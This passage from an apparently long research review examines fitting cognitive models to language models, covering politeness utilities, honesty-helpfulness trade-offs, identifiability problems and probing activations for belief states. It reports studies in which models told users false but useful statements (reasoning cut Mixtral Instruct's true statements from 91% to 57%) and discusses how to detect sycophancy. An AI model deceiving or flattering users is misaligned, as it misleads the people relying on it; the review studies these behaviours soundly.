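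Reasoning may not have caused the rise, because the language model changed too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered without reasoning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash was likewise compared with 2.5 Flash, and ChatGPT-4o with o4-mini. Only the comparison between low and medium budgets kept the model the same, and it showed no significant difference in φ.

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, checked default behaviour without fitting any utilities. They gave Yoon and colleagues' scenarios to 11 language models and compared the choices each model made with no stated goal to those it made under each instructed goal. GPT-4o's default choices had a rank correlation of 0.99 with its choices under the informative goal. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and six other models, default choices were closest to those made under the goal of being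 both informative and kind. So language models do not typically lean strongly towards informing.

Murthy and colleagues also told the closed models to be informative, to be kind, or to be both. The informative goal raised φ and the informational weight ω_inf, the kind goal sharply lowered both, and the combined goal brought φ closer to the middle. φ shifted much more than it did in people, where it ranged only from 0.36 to 0.49. The informational weight changed across the goals much as it did in people, but the other two weights did not. The kind goal raised people's social weight, whereas in the models it mainly raised the presentational weight, which fits a speaker trying to seem kind.

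The language models received stronger instructions than the human participants, which could explain part of the exaggeration. The participants read that the speaker wanted to make someone feel good "but not necessarily give informative feedback". The models were told to make someone feel good "rather than" give informative feedback, in both the question and the system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation. The fitted values also aren't strictly comparable, because a longer rating scale lowers the social weight needed to produce the same choices, and Murthy and colleagues left out the cost of negation that Yoon and colleagues had included for people.

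### Honesty against usefulness

An earlier study, *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024), tested reasoning more cleanly because it kept the language model the same and changed only whether the prompt asked for reasoning. Language models acted as a guide for tourists picking mushrooms. Each mushroom's tastiness was the sum of a score for its colour and a score for its pattern. The tourist would pick one of three mushrooms after hearing a single statement from the guide, such as "Spots are +1".

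A statement could be true but useless if it described a colour that none of the three mushrooms had. It could also be false but useful, if it exaggerated the score of the best mushroom's pattern. The researchers modelled the guide's utility as

U = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

Honesty is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Helpfulness is the average score of the mushroom the tourist would pick after hearing the statement. A false statement has the same utility as a true one when it raises that average by 2(1 − λ)/λ. This is half a point when λ is 0.8 and 3.7 points when λ is 0.35, on a scale where mushrooms score from −3 to 3.

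| Language model | λ without reasoning | λ with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Reasoning made several of these models more useful but less truthful. Mixtral Instruct's true statements fell from 91% to 57%, while its useful ones rose from 72% to 83%. Its written reasoning was often only about steering the tourist to the best mushroom. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo nearly always produced a statement that was both true and useful. Feedback training improved truthfulness and usefulness in the two models that Liu and colleagues could compare before and after it. In Llama 2, for example, true statements rose from 41% to 59%.

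In a second experiment, the language model had to either make a given statement or stay silent, which forced more direct conflicts. An instruction to care only about the tourist's choice hardly affected GPT-4 Turbo without reasoning (λ was 0.15), but λ rose to 0.75 with reasoning. The figures for GPT-4 were 0.10 and 0.70. GPT-4 Turbo also reached 0.75 when the researchers replaced the mushrooms with houses or restaurant dishes, but it mostly avoided false statements when given no goal.

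Reasoning moved Liu and colleagues' models away from honesty and Murthy and colleagues' models towards informing. These results do not necessarily conflict, because "helpful" in the mushroom task means improving someone's decision, which has little to do with sparing their feelings. In both studies, though, reasoning strengthened the effect of some of the goals stated in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues' results also show that a fitted weight can move in the opposite direction to behaviour. With reasoning, telling GPT-4 Turbo to be honest raised the share of its chosen statements that were true from 94% to 99%. But λ also rose, from 0.06 to 0.20, which on its own would suggest that GPT-4 Turbo had become less honest.

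### A signature of sycophancy?

A sycophantic chatbot tends to put pleasing users ahead of telling them the truth. Murthy and colleagues proposed that sycophancy would appear in the fitted values as a low φ, a high presentational weight, and low informational and social weights. On this account, the chatbot tries to appear kind but gives little weight to how the listener feels or what they learn.

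Murthy and colleagues found this pattern in all three families of closed models when the prompt told the models to make someone feel good rather than inform them. The change was sharpest between no reasoning and a low reasoning budget. This shows that the fitting procedure detects an instruction to please, but not that it can detect unprompted sycophancy, which is the kind that worries developers. They suggested testing the procedure on models trained to be sycophantic, but had not done so.

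It is also unclear whether this combination of weights is the right one. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), which is about role-playing chatbots with agreeable personalities, cites a definition of "social sycophancy" as excessive preservation of face, meaning a person's public image. If that means the user's face, sycophancy should produce a high social weight. This task may not separate the two possibilities, because a speaker who wants to please and one who wants to seem kind both favour "amazing". The only difference the polite-speech model predicts is that the speaker who wants to seem kind will favour it more strongly.

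The closed models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published a fit of the polite-speech model to newer ones. Later work suggests how to run the missing test. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes training language models towards particular values. To choose the values, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet rate how likely each of 3,602 values was to encourage sycophancy if training overemphasised it. More than half had ratings that counted as encouraging sycophancy, while intellectual honesty was among those rated as carrying no such risk. The experiment also included a control trained on random values. If the proposed signature is sound, it should appear as models like these become more sycophantic, but not in the controls.

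### What changes during training

Murthy and colleagues also followed the weights through feedback training, using every combination of two small open models, two sets of feedback and two training methods:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Feedback | UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, or Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which stresses helpfulness and harmlessness |
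| Method | PPO, which uses a separate reward model, or DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers |

In these eight configurations, the largest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to a higher informational weight and HH-RLHF to a higher social weight, as the researchers had expected from the datasets' contents. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. Qwen kept a higher informational weight than Llama throughout, and training both on the same feedback did not make their weights converge.

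The choice between PPO and DPO mainly affected φ. PPO brought φ to around 0.7 in all four configurations, while under DPO it approached 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama. Qwen's high φ may matter less than it seems to, because φ influences the choice of remark only through the presentational weight, which was lower for Qwen than for Llama.

The study used only two starting models, so it is hard to say how general their influence is. All eight configurations began with a round of ordinary training on the preferred answers, and PPO's reward model had learned partly from the same two sets of feedback. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap, together with the short training, may have masked differences between the methods.

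A more basic concern is that the polite-speech model will produce weights even for a language model that answers erratically, and those weights may not describe any trade-off. Llama may be such a model. Zhao and Hawkins gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct nearly the same task and found almost no relationship between its choices and people's, and models of that size often failed to answer the multiple-choice question at all.

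### How well does the model fit?

Murthy and colleagues held back a fifth of the closed models' answers and used the fitted parameter values to predict them. The mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for values drawn at random. If a chatbot always picks the same remark, a forecast that gives that remark a probability of 54% and spreads the rest evenly over the other seven has an error of 0.03. A forecast that gives it 35% has an error of 0.06.

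The fitted values are clearly better than random ones, but both were tested in the same polite-speech model, with the same word meanings, so the test can't show that this model describes chatbots better than another would. The held-back answers also came from the same combinations of language model, goal and star rating as the answers used for fitting, so the average of the fitting answers for each combination might have predicted them just as well. A harder test would be to fit the model without the three-star scenarios, for example, and then predict the answers to them.

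For a rough comparison, the mean squared error between people's choices and the chatbot's in Zhao and Hawkins's experiment was 0.026 for GPT-4o and 0.048 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two studies used different rating scales and may have averaged their errors differently, but people's answers, with no fitting, might predict some chatbots about as well as the fitted model does.

Repeating Yoon and colleagues' comparison of seven versions of the model on chatbots would be a good next step, especially since the sycophancy signature depends on telling the social and presentational goals apart. Convention might also explain chatbots' polite wording. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* models human politeness as a mixture of pursuing one's own goals and following what the community usually says. A language model trained on human text might say "wasn't terrible" mostly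 because people do, in which case all three weights would reflect habit rather than goals.

Researchers could also measure how kind each remark is instead of assuming that kindness rises evenly with the number of stars. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) applied the polite-speech model to differences between cultures. It took the social value of each remark from people's ratings and then compared several versions of the model.

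Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the second-order speaker may be too complex for its parameters to be estimated reliably, and that their sampling method does not guarantee stable, unbiased results. They also note that the three goals come from studies of people and may not be the best ones for describing language models.

### Beyond eight remarks

Chatbots normally answer in their own words rather than choosing from a list. When Zhao and Hawkins let people and three language models answer the same scenarios freely, 527 of the 1,248 answers described the work with an adjective in the way the original experiment required, and only 35 of those used negation. Negated remarks, which the polite-speech model explains best, are therefore rare in free conversation. When the work was poor, the language models often combined a compliment with a suggestion, which can be both kind and informative.

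In their free answers, the language models also hedged more than people did when the work was good, though human judges still preferred the models' answers to people's 66% of the time. None of the eight remarks contains a hedge such as "I think" or "perhaps", so the fitted weights can't reflect this hedging.

Murthy and colleagues tried to extend their method to free text, but smaller language models failed to produce a set of alternative remarks that covered the full range from terrible to amazing. The researchers also had difficulty using the probabilities of these remarks in the RSA calculation.

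## How can fitting a cognitive model to a black box mislead?

A fitting procedure returns numbers whatever data it receives, so researchers can get a prior, an α or a set of utility weights from a chatbot's answers even when the cognitive model is wrong or the chatbot was mostly reacting to the order of the options. Psychologists have argued over such problems for years because they also fit models to something they can't see inside. Some of their remedies work better on networks than on people.

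### Different parameters, same behaviour

A parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value. Suppose a language model is given one clue and then puts the odds of hypothesis A over hypothesis B at 3 to 1. It may have started with even odds and treated the clue as 3-to-1 evidence for A, or it may have started at 3 to 1 and not updated on the clue. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so a single answer determines only their product.

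Extra conditions can separate these explanations. If the 3 to 1 odds came from the clue, a second independent clue of the same strength should raise them to 9 to 1, but if they came from the prior, they should not change. The researcher can also ask the question with no clue. *Plinko* (2021), a study of how people learn statistical patterns, likewise records what each participant expects before showing any evidence, because many different beliefs could produce the same responses. Stating a prior may affect what a person says next, but a researcher can avoid this with a language model by asking each question in a new conversation.

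Such designs still depend on assumptions about the learner. Suppose the odds are 3 to 1 after one clue and 5.2 to 1 after two. A learner that gives both clues full weight must have started with odds of 1.7 to 1 and treated each clue as 1.7-to-1 evidence. But a learner that started with even odds, treated each clue as 3-to-1 evidence and gave the second clue half weight would produce the same results. The no-clue condition would distinguish these two learners, but testing each further assumption of this kind requires another condition.

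The Bayesian Sampler, which Zhu and Griffiths used to explain incoherent probability judgements, has a similar problem. Its average judgement depends only on the ratio of the prior's strength, β, to the number of imagined cases, N. A learner with 8 cases and a β of 1 gives the same averages as one with 16 cases and a β of 2. But for an event with an underlying probability of 0.5, repeated judgements have a standard deviation of 0.14 with 8 cases and 0.10 with 16. Ku and colleagues report that language models' repeated judgements vary most when the average is in the middle of the scale, as the Bayesian Sampler predicts. Repeating each question could therefore help to identify N, if researchers can allow for the effect of temperature on the spread.

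In a speaker model, α multiplies the whole utility. With α at 4 and weights of 0.6 for informing and 0.2 for pleasing, the products are 2.4 and 0.8. Doubling α to 8 and halving the weights leaves both products unchanged, so the modelled speaker makes the same choices. Yoon and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by requiring the weights to add up to 1, which here gives an α of 3.2 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

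This constraint makes the answer unique, but it also makes each weight depend on the other goal. Suppose training triples the product for pleasing to 2.4 and leaves the one for informing at 2.4. Both weights are now 0.5, and α is 4.8. The informational weight has fallen by a third, although informing contributes as much to each remark's score as before. A study that reports the weights without α can't show which goal changed.

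α is hard to interpret by itself. Scontras and colleagues say that it generally has no direct theoretical meaning, and that it trades off against the number of levels of reasoning in the model. In the game with the blue square, blue circle and green square, the basic pragmatic listener with α at 1.32 interprets every word in the same way as a listener who reasons one level deeper with α at 1. Both give the blue square a probability of 0.64 after "blue", and no amount of data from that game can separate them. In language models, the sampling temperature has a similar effect. If a chatbot's one-token answers fit an α of 4 at temperature 1, the same network's answers will fit an α of 8 at temperature 0.5.

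### Parameter and model recovery

Researchers can check for these problems before they query any chatbot. In parameter recovery, they choose parameter values, simulate the answers that a learner with those values would give, and run their fitting procedure on the simulated answers. If the procedure returns roughly the original values across the range that matters, the design can identify the parameters. The simulation should use the same conditions and number of answers as the real study.

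For the learner that starts even and treats each clue as 3-to-1 evidence, the true probabilities of A are 75% after one clue and 90% after two. With 100 simulated answers in each condition, the observed rates could easily be 79% and 87% by chance. The fitted prior odds would then be 2.1 to 1, so a learner with no initial preference would appear to have one. With 10,000 answers in each condition, errors of typical size might give 75.4% and 89.7%, and the fitted prior odds would be 1.08 to 1. Hardly any psychologist could get that many answers from one person, but a language model can easily supply them.

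Model recovery applies the same idea to a choice between models. Researchers simulate data from each candidate model, fit every candidate to each simulated data set, and count how often the model that generated the data fits best. This would be a useful check on Bigelow and colleagues' contrast between model selection and model averaging. If simulated learners that average were often classified as selectors, a steep curve from GPT-3.5 would not show whether it was selecting or averaging.

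Both checks show only that the procedure works when one of the simulated models is true. The procedure may recover the weights of a simulated polite speaker perfectly and still return meaningless weights for a chatbot that chooses its words in some other way. For example, the false priors that Cui and Yu described arose from treating a model that copied proportions as one that sampled from its beliefs.

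Some rival models also give identical outputs in a given task. *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (Xue and Rahnev, 2026) discusses this problem for the claim that people explicitly apply Bayes's rule. Xue and Rahnev recommend a task simple enough to allow only a few plausible models, with enough conditions to tell them apart. For instance, a participant could judge which way a striped patch tilts under four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast, giving 64 combinations. They report that models that don't use Bayes's rule have so far fitted people's confidence judgements better than models that do.

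Language models suit such designs because extra experimental conditions are easy to add. But the approach helps less with open-ended conversation, where nobody can list all the plausible cognitive models.

### Bayesian "just-so stories"

A model's flexibility is a problem even when the data can identify every parameter. *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) argued that Bayesian modellers could make almost any behaviour look close to optimal by adjusting the prior, the likelihood or the utility function after seeing the data. It added that modellers rarely tested simpler non-Bayesian accounts, which often predict much the same behaviour, and neglected evidence about the mind from biology and evolution. *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (Jones and Love, 2011) had made a related criticism, comparing the attempt to explain behaviour from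 rational principles alone with behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside.

One case that Marcus and Davis (2013) examined in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* was a study in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to guess the length of a poem after hearing that a friend's favourite line was, say, line 5. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's Bayesian model took its prior from an online collection of poems and assumed that every line was equally likely to be the favourite. Marcus and Davis looked at a list of favourite passages and found that most came from the beginning or end of a poem, which would change the model's predictions considerably. The original graph also showed total length, which guarantees some agreement between the model and people's guesses, because a poem with a fifth line must have at least five lines.

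Zhu and Griffiths made a similar assumption about current ages in their lifespan chains.

Marcus and Davis also objected to how researchers chose their tasks. One model, which combined Newton's laws with errors in perception, closely predicted people's judgements about whether towers of blocks would fall. When Marcus and Davis applied it to weights on a balance beam, which obey the same laws, it predicted that people would answer correctly for a wide range of arrangements. But children and many adults make systematic mistakes, such as counting the weights and ignoring how far they are from the middle.

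Marcus and Davis also criticised the first RSA study. In Frank and Goodman's model, the speaker chose words in proportion to how specific they were, which is the same as setting α to 1. L1 then gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 after "blue". If the speaker always chose the best word, as standard decision theory recommends, the probability would be 1, and the model would fit people's answers much worse. The experiment asked people to divide $100 between the possible words, which discourages all-or-nothing answers. Marcus and Davis suspected that everyone would have chosen "circle" for the blue circle if the question had asked for a single word.

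Researchers now usually estimate α from the data, so they no longer have to choose between these rules in advance. But this also makes the model harder to disprove. In this game, with an even prior and no word costs, they can match any probability between 0.5 and 1 for the blue square by adjusting α, so only answers that favoured the circle would count against the model. Choosing the alternative utterances gives them another way to improve the fit. To really test the model, they have to use the α estimated from one game to predict behaviour in another.

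### The Bayesian reply

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bowers and Davis had confused a framework with a model. A particular Bayesian model makes predictions that can turn out false, whereas the Bayesian framework, like the general idea that thought emerges from networks of simple units, is judged by whether it produces useful models. They agreed that Bayesian models have many adjustable parts, but said that other kinds of model have at least as many and that these are less explicit. For example, several neural-network models of reading tie a word's starting activation to the logarithm of its frequency simply because that fits the data.

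They also denied that Bayesian modellers usually want to show that people are optimal. The ideal solution helps explain why people behave as they do, much as aerodynamics helps explain the shape of wings. An account of a bird's muscles and bones might predict its flight more accurately, but it answers a different question. On this view, a Bayesian model should be judged mainly against other accounts of the problem the mind is solving. Griffiths and colleagues pointed out that many Bayesian modellers compare their models with non-Bayesian ones anyway, in one case with seven.

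Bowers and Davis answered, with some justification, that much of the excitement about Bayesian research came from strong claims of near-optimal performance. They had quoted several such claims in their original article, including one from the study that used questions about poems. Griffiths and colleagues defended that study as a rare case where the claim was reasonable, because its priors came from real-world data. But the evidence about favourite lines shows that measuring the prior isn't enough to justify the claim if the likelihood is a guess.

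### Plausible or just easy to think of?

Griffiths had by then found another reason for caution about fitted priors. Bonawitz and Griffiths (2010), in *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models*, analysed a learner that can't consider every hypothesis. It first generates a limited set, in which each hypothesis h comes up with probability q(h), and then applies Bayes's rule to that set. If the learner generates enough hypotheses, its behaviour looks like that of an ordinary Bayesian with a prior proportional to

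p(h) × q(h)

where p(h) is how plausible the learner finds the hypothesis. Suppose two hypotheses are equally plausible, but one comes to mind three times as often. A researcher who fits an ordinary Bayesian model will report a 3-to-1 prior.

Bonawitz and Griffiths tested this on 40 students, who had to work out which toy blocks could make others light up. The hidden rule ranked the blocks by strength. Half the students first read a story in which teachers used children's height to predict who would win a game, while the others read a version about shirt colour. The height story made the ranking rule easier to find. Of those who read it, 65% described the rule correctly, compared with 35% of the others. With so few students, this difference just missed statistical significance, but the height group also made better predictions about new pairs of blocks. When the researchers then told students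 the rule, both groups found it similarly convincing, with average ratings of 5.3 and 5.6 out of 7.

The story therefore seems to have changed which rules the students thought of, but not how plausible they found them. In *Considering Psychological Mechanisms Can Change the Interpretation of Bayesian Models*, Bonawitz and Griffiths (2026) report three experiments that support this distinction and produced results that a Bayesian model with a fixed prior could not explain.

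A language model that answers freely has to produce a hypothesis, whereas one that chooses from a list only has to evaluate the options. In the Wavelength study, Qwen picked better clues from a set of candidates than it gave when asked directly. A prior fitted to a model's free answers may therefore fail to predict its choices from a list. Researchers can run both versions of a task with little effort, and a large difference would show that the "prior" depends partly on how easily the model generates each answer.

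### Do the criticisms apply to networks?

The objection that researchers can adjust a Bayesian model's priors to fit the data is weaker for networks than for people. Researchers can estimate a network's prior from the answers it gives when shown no evidence, repeat the measurement thousands of times, and then keep that prior fixed. They can also test the model on many related tasks, which makes it harder to defend a model chosen because it fit one task.

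A network's function is also better known than the human mind's in one respect. Developers write down a network's training objective, as Ku and colleagues emphasise, but nobody can look up what evolution optimised the mind to do. An ideal text predictor is therefore a natural standard for a network trained to predict text. This argument gives less support to the RSA and polite-speech models, because next-token prediction does not require a network to balance informing against pleasing, and companies often keep the details of later training private.

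Psychologists can use facts about people's memory and perception to rule out implausible models of human behaviour, but those facts are little help in ruling out models of a neural network. For example, the window model that Bigelow and colleagues used for coin flips includes only the last five flips because it came from a theory about people's short-term memory, but a transformer can use its whole prompt. Networks have limits of their own, such as their size and training text, and a good model would be based on those.

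Researchers can also measure how much a cognitive model leaves out. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a method that first trains a neural network to imitate a Bayesian model and then fine-tunes the network to predict how people learn concepts. The resulting network made better predictions than the original Bayesian models, and the differences between their predictions revealed patterns in people's behaviour that the Bayesian models had missed. The paper suggests applying the method to rival Bayesian models and comparing the results.

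The method should also work on a language model's answers and would benefit from their unlimited supply. But a flexible network can become more accurate by learning quirks tied to the test, such as the language model's preference for the first option, so researchers would still have to find out what the network had learned.

### Stated answers and token probabilities

Researchers can ask a language model for a judgement or read the probabilities it gives to the relevant words. Hu and Levy (2023) found that these methods can disagree, and that prompting was generally the worse measure of what models had learned about language. A cognitive model's parameter fitted to results from one method may therefore not describe results from the other.

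A language model's choices can depend on whether it reasons before it answers. According to Ku and colleagues, language models choose between gambles almost perfectly rationally when they reason step by step. Without it, their choices are noisy and sometimes don't depend on the probabilities at all. A cognitive model of risk-taking fitted to one set of choices would badly misdescribe the other. Ku and colleagues relate this to the distinction in cognitive science between competence (an underlying ability) and performance (the behaviour that a test records).

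A cognitive model also needs a rule that connects its output to the recorded response, which Scontras and colleagues call a linking function. A rating on a scale is not automatically a probability. Even a yes/no answer about whether a sentence is true can be hard to interpret. They cite several researchers who treat the answer as a judgement about whether a speaker would use the sentence, which already involves pragmatic reasoning.

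In their polite-speech study of chatbots, Murthy and colleagues used yes/no questions to find out the literal meaning each language model assigned to phrases such as "not amazing". If the answers already included some pragmatic interpretation, the polite-speech model added more, and the fitted weights would have had to compensate. Asking the question in several ways would help, but no wording is sure to isolate a literal meaning.

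### Wording and order

Small changes to a prompt can alter the behaviour that a cognitive model is supposed to explain. In the coin-flip studies, changing the stated probability from 49% to 50%, or changing the language of the request, sometimes altered the network's answers. A prior fitted to those answers therefore reflects both the network and the prompt.

Researchers usually address this by using many wordings and reporting how much the estimates vary between them, as they do with different participants. But the set includes only wordings the researchers thought to write, so it doesn't represent a population the way a group of people can.

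Randomising the order of the options doesn't fully correct for position bias. Suppose a chatbot prefers a kind remark to a frank one by 3 to 1 and also favours whichever option comes first by 3 to 1. It will choose the kind remark 90% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. With random ordering, the average is 70%, or odds of 2.3 to 1, so a model that ignores position will underestimate the preference for kindness. Adding a parameter for position would recover the 3 to 1 preference.

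Murthy and colleagues listed their eight remarks in random order. This prevents position from favouring any one remark on average, but position can still distort the fitted values. Eight remarks can appear in 40,320 orders, so correcting for position would require a simplifying assumption about its effect.

### Familiar experiments and disappearing models

A language model's training data may include a description of the experiment used to test it. The kettle prices date from 2014 and the polite-speech scenarios from 2020, years before developers trained the chatbots that researchers tested on them. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) raises a related problem with language models that offer explanations of human decisions, and wants researchers to rule out, among other weaker possibilities, that the models are reproducing textbook explanations or published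 experimental protocols. When researchers study the language model itself, the fitted parameters may describe the people in the original paper rather than the model.

New material, like that in the ProteinWorld test, helps guard against memorisation. A new cover story can stop a language model from recalling a particular question, but not from applying a famous result such as the gambler's fallacy. A stricter test changes the situation so that the remembered answer is wrong. "It cost 10,000", said of a kettle, suggests exaggeration if the price is in dollars but is believable in yen, so an RSA listener should then take it literally. Outsiders usually can't search a closed model's training data, so these tests can make memorisation a less likely explanation but seldom rule it out.

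Companies also change closed models without renaming them, and withdraw others. Two versions of GPT-3.5, for example, gave different results in the light puzzle. OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-003, so nobody outside the company can run new tests of whether it selected hypotheses or averaged over them.

Publishing every prompt and answer lets other researchers fit new cognitive models to old data, but not add conditions. If a study includes an open model with fixed weights, they can run new conditions on that model, though the results may not carry over to the closed ones. In the coin-flip study, most of the open models did not show GPT-3.5's sharp switch.

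### Human goals from human models

Researchers who fit the polite-speech model to any set of answers will get a mixture of informing, pleasing and trying to give a certain impression. If they fitted it to a toy that always played a recording of "It was amazing", most of the weight would go to pleasing or seeming kind.

Random answers could mislead in a less obvious way. If a chatbot picked remarks at random, α would be close to 0 and the weights would have almost no effect on the predicted choices. The data would then provide almost no information about the weights, so the posterior would stay close to the prior. With a uniform prior, like the one Murthy and colleagues used, each weight would average about one third. That would look like an even balance between three goals, although it came from the prior. Showing the full posterior next to the prior would reveal the problem.

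How much this matters depends on the claim. Williams and Drayson point out that a model of inputs and outputs can be meant to describe something real or just to be a useful tool. If someone uses utility weights only to predict how a chatbot's remarks will change under new instructions, accurate predictions are enough. But anyone who says that the chatbot itself cares more about seeming kind than about the truth also needs evidence that other explanations fail.

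One way to get such evidence is to fit a rival model without goals, such as one that predicts each remark from how often it occurs in similar human conversations. Another is to change how important a goal is without naming it. For example, if the baker plans to enter the cake in a competition tomorrow, honest feedback is more valuable, so the informational weight should rise. But people also respond to such situations and write about them, so a network that only reproduced patterns in human text might pass this test too.

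Researchers can also start from what is known about networks, as McCoy and colleagues did when they derived their predictions about ciphers from next-token training. Under a model of careful human decoding, much of the pattern in GPT-4's errors would have looked like noise.

### The minimum checks

A reader should expect a study that fits a cognitive model to a network to meet at least these conditions:

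1. The paper says what its parameters are meant to describe (a pattern in the answers, a procedure or something stored in the network) and limits its conclusions to the systems and tasks it tested.
2. The researchers settled the priors, word meanings, alternatives and decision rule before seeing the answers, or they show how the results change under other reasonable choices.
3. They recovered known parameter values from simulated data of the same size and design, and they report the uncertainty of each estimate. For a speaker model, they report α along with the weights.
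4. They fitted simpler rivals to the same data, including one without human goals or beliefs, and used model recovery to check that the comparison could tell the models apart.
5. The fitted model predicted behaviour in new conditions. More answers from the old conditions, which is what the held-out test of the polite-speech model used, are not enough.
6. The conclusions hold across several wordings and option orders, and across stated answers and token probabilities where both are available.
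7. Some of the material is new, and at least one condition makes the well-known published answer wrong.
8. The paper gives the exact model version, date and temperature, and includes the prompts and raw answers.

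## Do the fitted quantities match anything inside the network?

Researchers fit a prior or utility weight to describe a chatbot's answers. It might also correspond to something the network computes, and researchers with access to the network's activations can look for it. Examining the activations goes beyond the 2023 definition of cognitive interpretability, which covers only inputs and outputs, but it tests behavioural models in a way that collecting more answers can't.

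One approach is to record a network's activations on many inputs and fit a probe, a simple formula that estimates the quantity from the activations. A linear probe, the most common kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and sums the results. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain information about the quantity.

But the network may not use that information. For example, a network that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative probably has activations that reveal each review's length, but length might not affect its output. To find out, researchers have to change the activations to represent a different value and check whether the output changes as the cognitive model predicts.

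### Decoding the topics of a document

In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) looked for topics in language models' activations. They reasoned from de Finetti's theorem, which implies that when the order of observations doesn't matter, predicting the next one correctly is equivalent to inferring their hidden source with Bayes's rule. Word order matters in text, but a document's topics depend little on it, so they expected next-token training to make networks encode topics.

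The researchers compared the networks with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. The table shows how often a linear probe picked the same main topic as this method from 20 possible topics. Random guessing would match 5% of the time.

| Network | Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
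| GPT-2 Large | 62.4% | 88.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.6% | 87.3% |
| BERT | 56.3% | 84.9% |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 27.3% | 58.1% |

Training clearly helped, but the probe could still find the main topic of most Wikipedia articles using a network with random weights. Individual words carry a lot of information about a topic. On artificial documents, a simple model that treated words separately did slightly better than a trained transformer (86% against 83%).

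As a further check, Zhang and colleagues trained five transformers on documents built from five different sets of topics. Probes for a set of topics worked well only on a network trained on that set, so the networks had learned more than a distinct code for each word. The study included no interventions, so it can't show whether the networks used the topics to predict text.

### Belief states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for a more exactly defined quantity, the belief state. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, where the belief state is the posterior over the Markov model's hidden states given the tokens so far.

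A belief state can contain more than a forecast of the next token. In one of their examples, a process repeats a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random digit comes next. After 10, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance of a 0 is therefore 50% in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A good predictor has to distinguish the two cases even though its forecast for the next digit is the same.

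For one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. Researchers used a linear probe to find the same pattern in the transformer's 64 final-layer activations. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern disappeared.

A second process had many belief states with identical next-token forecasts. The distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than the distances between the forecasts (R² = 0.31). But this arrangement appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all layers. They acknowledged that they had not tested whether the networks used these representations for Bayesian updating.

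### From small networks to language models

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models, including Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each language model read a separate sequence of 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models. Most of the hidden Markov models were new, so the language models had probably not seen them in training. Linear probes recovered the belief states with R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

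The researchers then replaced the activations at the last ten positions with ones representing a different belief. Doing this in the final third of the layers moved the next-letter predictions close to those the new belief implied. The altered predictions were about as accurate for the new belief as the unaltered ones had been for the original. Inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect. The network therefore appears to use something in that part of its activations.

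The network could still be using only the next-letter forecast. That forecast is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief state, so changing the belief usually changes the forecast too. Balcells and colleagues tried changing the belief while keeping the forecast fixed. They could detect the change in later layers, but could not establish whether it affected predictions further ahead. In the repeating process above, one could test this by replacing the belief that follows 01 with the one that follows 10. If the network uses the belief itself, the next forecast should stay at 50% and the one after it should change.

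*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar intervention on transformers that tracked several interacting agents. After researchers inserted a belief from another sequence, the network predicted that sequence's next token almost as well as an unaltered network predicted the next token of its own sequence. These interventions matter because an accurate probe can identify the wrong part of the activations. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes fitted without regularisation (usually a penalty on large weights) tend to identify features that fail under intervention.

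Sequences of letters are also much simpler than ordinary text, where nobody knows the true hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known hidden state to text written by Gemma 2 2B. At each token, he pushed Gemma's activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one occasionally switched to a neighbour. He then trained a small transformer on the text. A probe of this transformer recovered an ideal observer's beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. But a probe of a control transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the decodable information therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only a little from knowing which one was likely to follow.

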